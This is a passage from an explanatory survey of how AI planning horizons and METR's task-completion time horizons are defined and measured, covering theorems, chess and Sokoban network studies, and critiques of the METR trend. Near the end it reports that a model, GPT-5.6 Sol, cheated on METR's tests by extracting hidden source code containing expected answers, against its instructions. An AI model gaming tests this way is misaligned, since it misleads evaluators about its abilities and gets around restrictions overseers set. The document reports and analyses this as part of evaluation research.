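The definition Cohen and co-authors use doesn't specify how long a long time horizon is, and no fixed number of days would remain appropriate. Carlsmith points out that how short a horizon must be to be safe depends on how much a system can do in that time. A system that worked a hundred times faster than a person could do more than three months of human work in a day. Counting steps instead of days would not help much, because steps have no fixed length.

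A definition based on what a system is designed to do can also miss planning that arises from training. Carlsmith argues that a system trained to predict text could, if it became sophisticated enough, develop internal planning that its developers neither intended nor noticed. Chan and colleagues partly allow for this by also including what a system is trained to do, but training can have unintended results. Regulators would then need a way to detect planning in the finished system.

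Cohen would exempt language models that only imitate people, because their actions would be no more effective than a person's, even if the calculations behind them were superhuman. But Cohen accepts that further training towards another objective might unlock those hidden abilities. In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and rather weak reinforcement learning. As Ferreira notes, developers have since concentrated on making such systems carry out long tasks, so an exemption based on their origins in human text has become harder to apply.

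Finally, several short-sighted systems can together carry out a long plan. In the four-outcome world, a designer could plan the route to B, then reward one system for moving from start to hub and another for moving from hub to B. Together the two systems would reach B, although neither looks more than one step ahead.

In a more realistic example, Carlsmith imagines automating the strategic work of a company's chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. No single system is trying to maximise the company's long-term earnings, but the combination does. People could do some of the work themselves, which would let them check the rest, though Carlsmith expects competition to push companies towards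 automating those jobs too. No system would count as a long-term planning agent on its own, so a rule about such agents would have to apply to the company's whole arrangement of software and staff.

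## How can one tell how far ahead a system plans, and does looking further always help?

Behaviour alone can't show how far ahead a system plans. A stored table of good moves, like the fixed rule that reaches B in the four-outcome world, can produce the same actions as a long search. For example, someone could write down the best move for every tic-tac-toe position, and a player who followed the list would never lose.

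An agent may also be able to plan further ahead than its behaviour shows if the task doesn't reward doing so. In the four-outcome world, for example, an agent gains nothing by looking beyond the second step. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a similar limit for scheduling batteries, beyond which further information about the future adds no profit. People seem to plan only about as far as a problem requires. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants solved puzzles that required between one and eight steps of planning. For each group of puzzles, the model that best matched people's first attempts planned the minimum number of steps required. Someone who plans one step ahead on an easy puzzle may therefore be able to plan eight on a hard one.

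### What success at long goals reveals

The wider the range of goals a system can achieve, the less plausible it is that the system relies on a lookup table. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve enough different goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The simplest goals are to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, and the goal depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

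The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal with probability P, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1−δ)P. With δ = 0.2, the agent must achieve a goal at least 40% of the time if the best policy achieves it half the time.

We can then extract the agent's model by offering it choices. Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and we want to recover this figure from the agent's choices. We let it choose between two goals, both of which involve pushing the door ten times. The agent achieves the first if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The goals require different first actions, so we can see which one the agent has picked. Nothing it does later can change the odds of each push, so it should pick the likelier goal.

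If r is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 65%, so a perfect agent picks the second goal. If r is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 62%, so the agent picks the first. The switch at 7 out of 10 suggests that each push opens the door with a probability of about 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the less likely goal when the two probabilities are close, so its switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8. More pushes make the goal deeper and the estimate more precise.

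Repeating this for every action in every state recovers all the transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to another. If the true probability is p, the error is at most

√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The bound on the error shrinks as 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail, so goals a hundred times deeper make it ten times smaller. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.20 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 101 is more than four times p, so the agent could do well while knowing almost nothing about that event.

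Agents that handle only immediate goals don't need a model of their environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads to each outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover useful bounds on these probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals for the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same button whether the two buttons' chances of working were 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

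The researchers tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the guarantee did not apply to them. But the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment is finite and follows fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The four-outcome world breaks the last condition, because an agent that reaches B can never go back.

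Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state and to agents that act partly at random. For agents that randomise, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also gives a more efficient method, in which the agent chooses between the door opening several times in a row and failing to open several times in a row. The error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

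### Knowing the world and looking ahead

Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses this model to plan, or how the agent represents it internally. A huge table listing a good response to every goal would also meet the theorem's conditions, and the model would be spread across its entries.

Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has pushed the door enough times. It only needs to reason at the start, when it compares probabilities. Goal depth is therefore a better guide to how much an agent must know than to how many steps it looks ahead. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

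Levine explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. Experimenters vary how often the factor is present, tell the agent each frequency, and note the one at which it switches treatments. The agent must consider the treatments equally good at that frequency, which gives an equation for its estimates of their effects. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must contain an approximate causal model if it responds well to enough changes of this kind. The rewired thermostat lacked such a model.

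The decision in this theorem has no later consequences that affect the agent's score, so the agent never has to think beyond one step. Yet this agent needs a detailed causal model, while the agent with immediate goals in a fixed environment needs almost none. A good world model is therefore not evidence of a long planning horizon. To find the horizon, researchers have to study how a system reaches its decisions.

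### How many moves ahead do people plan?

Psychologists have long debated whether experts succeed mainly by recognising patterns or by searching further ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023) consider this question in their commentary *Searching for answers*. Researchers have usually tested it with chess, but the game is so complicated that they have struggled to predict individual players' moves.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room for planning.

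The researchers built a computer model of how a person chooses a move. It scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with a gap. It explores the most promising continuations first and abandons those that look poor. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do when their attention lapses. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to match each participant's moves. They then took planning depth to be the length of the best line of play the model found, counting both players' moves.

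This measure is indirect, so the researchers checked the model against other evidence. The model predicted about 41% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. It also helped predict how long people took to move and which squares they looked at.

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth increased by about one move, and their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They found similar trends among 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games.

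Deeper planning did not always improve play. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With 20 seconds, they planned about 0.6 moves deeper than with 5, but they played no better. The model suggests that they overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper.

The trends in estimated planning depth are more reliable than the depths themselves. By the model's estimate, people planned four to six moves ahead, more than they reported and more than some earlier studies found. The later moves in these plans are vague, and the model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When the researchers made it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise.

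Pattern recognition may also help experts plan further. Experienced players were better at remembering the features that the model uses to judge positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time, so they can search deeper.

### Future moves inside neural networks

Researchers can examine a neural network more directly by reading and changing the numbers it computes between input and output. Much of this work uses the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves, but the network can choose a move in a single pass without search. Used this way, it earned ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the website Lichess, which could suggest that it plays well from stored patterns.

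In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found that the network they studied looks ahead. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict moves from the network's internal numbers during chess puzzles. The probe predicted the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy.

A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces some of the network's internal numbers with those from a slightly different position. Changing the numbers for the square where a future move would end had an unusually large effect on which move the network chose in the present.

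Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the search to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves and starting with the one about to be played. The network had some information about the seventh move, but the probe was much less accurate at that distance, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit. The importance of later moves also varied greatly between kinds of position, so no single number describes how far the network looks. The network also considered alternative lines of play, since disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose another.

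The network doesn't always play the best move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move it would play if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have played the winning move at an intermediate layer but ended up choosing another. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of who would win favoured the position after the correct move over the position after the move it chose.

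The later layers seem to bias the network toward safe moves, while most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to weaken this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. Judging the network by its moves alone would therefore have underestimated its foresight.

Networks have learned to plan in games other than chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no built-in world model or planning procedure, but it appeared to form plans internally by evaluating possible routes for the boxes. It did so even in unfamiliar levels with extra boxes, which would be hard to explain by memorised solutions.

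Language models are harder to study because there is seldom one correct continuation. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a model writing a rhyming couplet might select the final word of a line before starting that line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this latent planning when it happens entirely inside the network, without visible reasoning. The weaker of the paper's two standards of evidence requires that a probe can read information about later text from the model's internal numbers. The stricter standard also requires that changing those numbers changes what the model writes.

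In the couplet, a probe that predicted the rhyme would meet only the weaker standard, since the word might be easy to guess from the previous line. If replacing the model's internal representation of that word led it to write a different line, that would meet the stricter standard. The same paper notes that earlier studies found information compatible with planning in some models, but did not establish where it forms or whether it moves through the network. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of planning to model size. Neither standard by itself gives a distance in words, so researchers can't yet compare a language model's look-ahead with Leela's on a common scale.

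### When looking further makes the plan worse

If an agent's model is accurate and computing time is unlimited, a longer planning horizon can't lead to worse decisions, as long as it doesn't exceed the horizon of the task. Engineers shorten the horizon to save computing time. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study how much value an agent can lose as a result. If the model is inaccurate, though, planning further ahead can lead to worse decisions.

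Suppose an agent faces ten separate choices. In each, it can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or try for a prize worth 1. The prize is one step away in the first choice, two in the second, and so on up to ten. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, but the agent's model wrongly uses 0.95. A single failure loses the prize.

For a prize one step away, the error doesn't change the agent's choice. The agent expects 0.95 and the true value is 0.8, but both are better than the certain reward of 0.5. The error grows with distance. At four steps the agent expects 0.95⁴, or 0.81, but the true value is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so it should have taken the certain reward. At ten steps it expects 0.60 and the true value is 0.11.

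Now suppose the agent ignores any prize beyond its planning horizon. The table shows its average total reward from the ten choices.

| Planning horizon (steps) | Model says 0.95 | Model says 0.8 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 3 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.45 |

With the wrong model, the agent does best when it plans three steps ahead, and at ten steps it does worse than an agent that never looks ahead. With the correct model, planning more than three steps ahead brings no further benefit but never hurts.

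The agent in this example is always too optimistic, but Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a long horizon can also hurt when errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Their agent estimates its model from limited experience and plans with a discount factor γ. They evaluate the resulting policy in the real environment with the task's own discount factor, γ₀, which is at least as large as γ.

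Their explanation is overfitting, which happens when a method fits accidents in its data as well as real patterns. If γ is 0, only one policy can be best (apart from ties), whatever the agent believes about where its actions lead. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on those beliefs. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and for a large enough γ, at least 256 of them could be best. The more candidates there are, the greater the risk that one looks best only because of luck in the data.

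Jiang and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on how much value the agent loses compared with the best policy. If it knows the rewards and has tried every action N times in every state, then with probability at least 1−ε the loss is no more than

R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2SAΠ/ε) / (2N) )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be best at that γ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls as the agent gathers more data. The formula is too loose to give the best γ in practice, but it shows why that value is often between 0 and γ₀.

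They tested this in 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. The task's discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The agents learned from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps.

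A similar pattern appeared when the agent had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. In a game called RockSample, the agent chose each move by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. Each small sample of futures gave only a rough picture of what would follow.

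More recent systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a world model for control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. When its developers varied only the planning horizon, the best horizon for each of the four tasks tested was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took over three times as long.

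### Horizon as a scale of ability

Given these results, planning horizon alone is a poor measure of ability. In the example with ten prizes, the agent with the longest horizon and the wrong model earns the least. The best horizon doesn't rank agents reliably either, because it is three steps for both models in the table even though one is much more accurate.

A capable agent might also shorten its horizon on purpose. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could plan with part of its data and use the rest to check which discount factor works best. In their tests, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor, whether data was scarce or plentiful. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) chooses a different horizon in each state, according to how quickly the model's errors build up there. An agent that did this would plan less far ahead in unfamiliar places, so it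 would score lower on a scale based on horizon, even though recognising the limits of its knowledge improves its decisions.

A long planning horizon is better evidence of ability when the agent predicts accurately across all of it and acts on those predictions. In van Opheusden and colleagues' study, experienced players partly fit this description, because they planned further and also overlooked less. Players who only had more time planned further but did not play better.

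An agent also doesn't need to foresee a whole task to complete it. Like Holtman's agent, the *HaM-World* agent looks only a few steps ahead and plans again after every action. Each new plan starts from the real state, so errors don't accumulate over the whole task. An AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, may therefore be far longer than its planning horizon.

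## What does the length of task an AI can complete measure?

It measures how difficult a task can be before an AI fails it more than half the time, with difficulty expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls this the AI's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own, though the name suggests foresight or endurance. AIs typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so an AI might take twenty minutes to complete a task that takes a person two hours.

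*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to compare AI systems with people in a unit that is easy to understand. Most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour, but a score of 60% on a test means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. The paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

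### From timed tasks to one number

METR's method starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt affects the geometric mean less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR couldn't get usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value for those.

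Next, each AI attempts every task several times, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR (2026) describes eight attempts as typical, though its current procedure uses six. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, α reflects how capable the AI is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1−p), are 1 when success and failure are equally likely. The left side is then 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

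METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points give a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. The chance of success rises slowly as tasks get shorter. It is 64% at half of 2 hours 17 minutes and 76% at a quarter, and it reaches 80% only when the length has fallen by a factor of more than five.

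The same curve reaches a 99% success rate for tasks of about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks GPT-5 can do, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

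### When models outrun the tasks

Progress has sped up since the original study. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year. At one doubling every 135 days, they grow 6.5-fold.

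METR's test set has too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that long tasks are scarce and that the time people need for them is more often a guess. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, but concluded within two months that this was much too conservative, even without taking the 12-hour figure literally.

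The figure Levine uses for May 2026, about 16 hours, is at the limit of what these tasks can measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI passes nearly every task, the data can show that its horizon is long but not the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%.

Cheating caused a further problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

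| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

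In November, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. That rate would multiply them by about ten every year. However, most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the newest and longest horizons are based on the fewest measured times.

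### Is every hour equally hard?

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AIs. This is true across METR's whole collection of software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found a range of task lengths where the relationship almost disappears.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, its human time and its similarity to other tasks. They then used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rises steadily at most task lengths but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

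Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The revised model also predicted results better than METR's approach on all twelve measures, using tasks that were not used to fit it. Predictions improved mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the two approaches give nearly the same results.

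Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI a single ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's time horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's figures may therefore be good measures of general ability at software tasks even where the conversion into human time is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian add that nothing guarantees that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond the present tasks, so a future jump from one week to one month might be trivial or enormous.

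The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis accounting for this uncertainty. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. METR's average also includes only people who succeeded, so it probably understates the difficulty of a task that half of people fail. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

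The doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts every AI's result by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have assigned better programmers to harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are, but doesn't have the data to check.

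A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, like new employees or freelancers. Someone who had worked on the same program for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an AI can do an experienced employee's daily work.

### Other kinds of work

Time horizons vary greatly between fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

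In some fields, how long a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own tests of video understanding, where the correlation was low. This makes sense, because someone may need two hours to watch a film and then a second to answer an easy question about it. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks. One AI could still be measurably better than another at such work, but expressing the difference in hours would be misleading.

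Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that AIs did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than they did on automatic tests.

The November update addresses this with tasks that have no automatic score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its staff grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving, as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

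Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon for this work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

The direction of this difference is credible, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Its size is less certain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would complete only 80% of them, however short they were.

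### Do longer tasks just give an AI more chances to fail?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of time horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of work, where a minute means a minute of human time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

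p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The half-life, h, is the AI's 50% time horizon. An AI with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds at 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks.

Ord found that this model fitted the data of Kwa and colleagues fairly well, even though it describes each AI with one number and METR's curve uses two. The model also agrees with METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the study, which reports that AIs often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

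The model predicts that the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, which would make GPT-5's 80% horizon 44 minutes. METR estimated 25 minutes. The table compares the two curves for GPT-5, both set to give a 50% success rate at 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Success by METR's curve | Success by the half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
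| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

GPT-5 therefore seems to fail more short tasks than it would at a constant failure rate, and METR's curve also predicts that it will complete more long ones.

Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence against a single failure rate. If chance mistakes were the main cause of failure, an AI that failed a task once would often succeed the next time. But in Nguyen and Fithian's data, all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. The flat stretch is also hard to explain with a single failure rate. An AI with a half-life of ten minutes should succeed at 87% of two-minute tasks and only 13% of half-hour tasks, yet the difficulty of METR's tasks hardly changes over this range.

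A modified version of Ord's idea can account for much of this. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, perhaps because it knows some programming tools much better than others. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 73 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes. The ratio is about a fifth, close to GPT-5's. The unfamiliar tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the familiar ones keep the success rate from collapsing at long lengths. In this version, the time horizon depends on both how rarely the AI makes mistakes and how many kinds of task it knows well.

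Ord also noticed that people's success falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. This may be because people notice and correct their mistakes, so an early mistake need not ruin the rest of the task. An AI that learned to do the same would improve most on the longest tasks.

### Is a time horizon a planning horizon?

If Ord's explanation is even partly right, an AI's time horizon can grow without any improvement in how far ahead it plans. Suppose a task has many steps and a mistake at any step causes the whole task to fail. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its accuracy improves to 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. Its time horizon has grown tenfold, but it may still plan only one step ahead.

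The time a task takes a human also doesn't measure how many steps an agent foresees. In the four-outcome world, a person could reach B in a few seconds. Suppose the sign at hub that identifies B is in a language nobody present can read, and deciphering it takes an hour. METR would classify this as a one-hour task, even though the plan still has two moves and an AI that could read the language would finish at once.

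METR excludes tasks that are just long lists of short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

In this example, the parts of the task have to depend on one another, which makes the time horizon more informative than a count of actions would be. But each part depends on earlier ones, so the programmer needs a good memory of past repairs. The programmer can't foresee the later problems, because nothing has revealed them yet. An agent that replans after every action, as Holtman's does, could do this task well.

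Some long tasks need foresight. A programmer who chooses a poor structure for a large program may discover the problem only weeks later, when fixing it would mean starting again. As METR adds tasks that last weeks, such choices may become more common, and success would then be better evidence of planning. Researchers could test this by giving AIs pairs of tasks that take people equally long, where a bad early decision is hard to recover from in only one. A system with a short planning horizon should do much worse on that one.

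### Task length as a scale of general ability

The AI researcher Richard Ngo used task length to define degrees of artificial general intelligence (AGI) two years before METR's study. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI would have to carry out plans such as founding a company. Ngo extends the scale to superintelligence by comparing a system with large groups of experts working together.

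A scale based on task length is attractive because it replaces one disputed threshold with a series of more definite ones. Long tasks also tend to contain many kinds of short tasks. Founding a company, for example, involves negotiation, arithmetic, writing and judging other people, so a system that could do it would probably have broad abilities.

METR's time horizon resembles Ngo's t, but the two use different tasks and standards of success. Ngo requires a system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. METR requires it only to complete half of a set of software tasks to a passing standard. A system can have a one-week time horizon in software and still not be a one-minute AGI if it does worse than people at enough kinds of one-minute task, such as interpreting a short video.

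These gaps between fields are a problem for Ngo's scale as well as for METR's data. The scale works best if systems master nearly all short tasks before long ones. If an AI can write a program that takes a person a week but can't reliably do some things a person does in a minute, no single value of t describes it well. The value would depend on which tasks count towards "most". But Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that a single number works well within METR's software tasks.

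### Task length as a degree of agency

A long time horizon is arguably a sign of agency. A person who gives an AI a week's work in a few sentences leaves it to choose the method, handle setbacks and decide what to do next. By Chan and colleagues' criteria, the system is more agentic because more of the task is underspecified. If nobody checks the work until the end, the AI also has more opportunity to do something its user didn't intend.

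The time horizon measures what an AI can complete when METR supplies the goal, the tools and the test of success, so it gives little evidence of how the AI behaves when nobody has given it a task. A system with a short horizon can still do harm, since a person needs only a moment to delete a company's records or transfer its money.

Under METR's measure, a thermostat that heats a house for a year gets no credit for running that long, because it is repeating a very short task. This fits the intuition that a thermostat has little agency, but it scores low because the task is easy for people. If METR included a calculation that would take a person a month by hand, it would count as a month's work, and an ordinary calculator program could complete it without being any more of an agent than the thermostat.

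Cheating shows most clearly how agency and the time horizon can differ. When GPT-5.6 Sol found a hidden answer, it worked towards a passing score in a way its instructions prohibited. METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which lowers the model's time horizon. That is sensible for estimating how much useful work a model can do, but the same attempts matter most for judging whether an AI will get around the restrictions people place on it.

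## Do the definitions rank the same systems in the same order?

The definitions don't rank the same systems in the same order, partly because they score different things. Universal intelligence and goal-directedness score an agent's policy, optimisation power scores a result, and empowerment and POWER score an agent's position. Some of the definitions still agree exactly in very simple worlds, and several agree roughly about current language models. The table shows the results for the four-outcome world, with random actions as the default for optimisation power.

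| Measure | What it scores | Results, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
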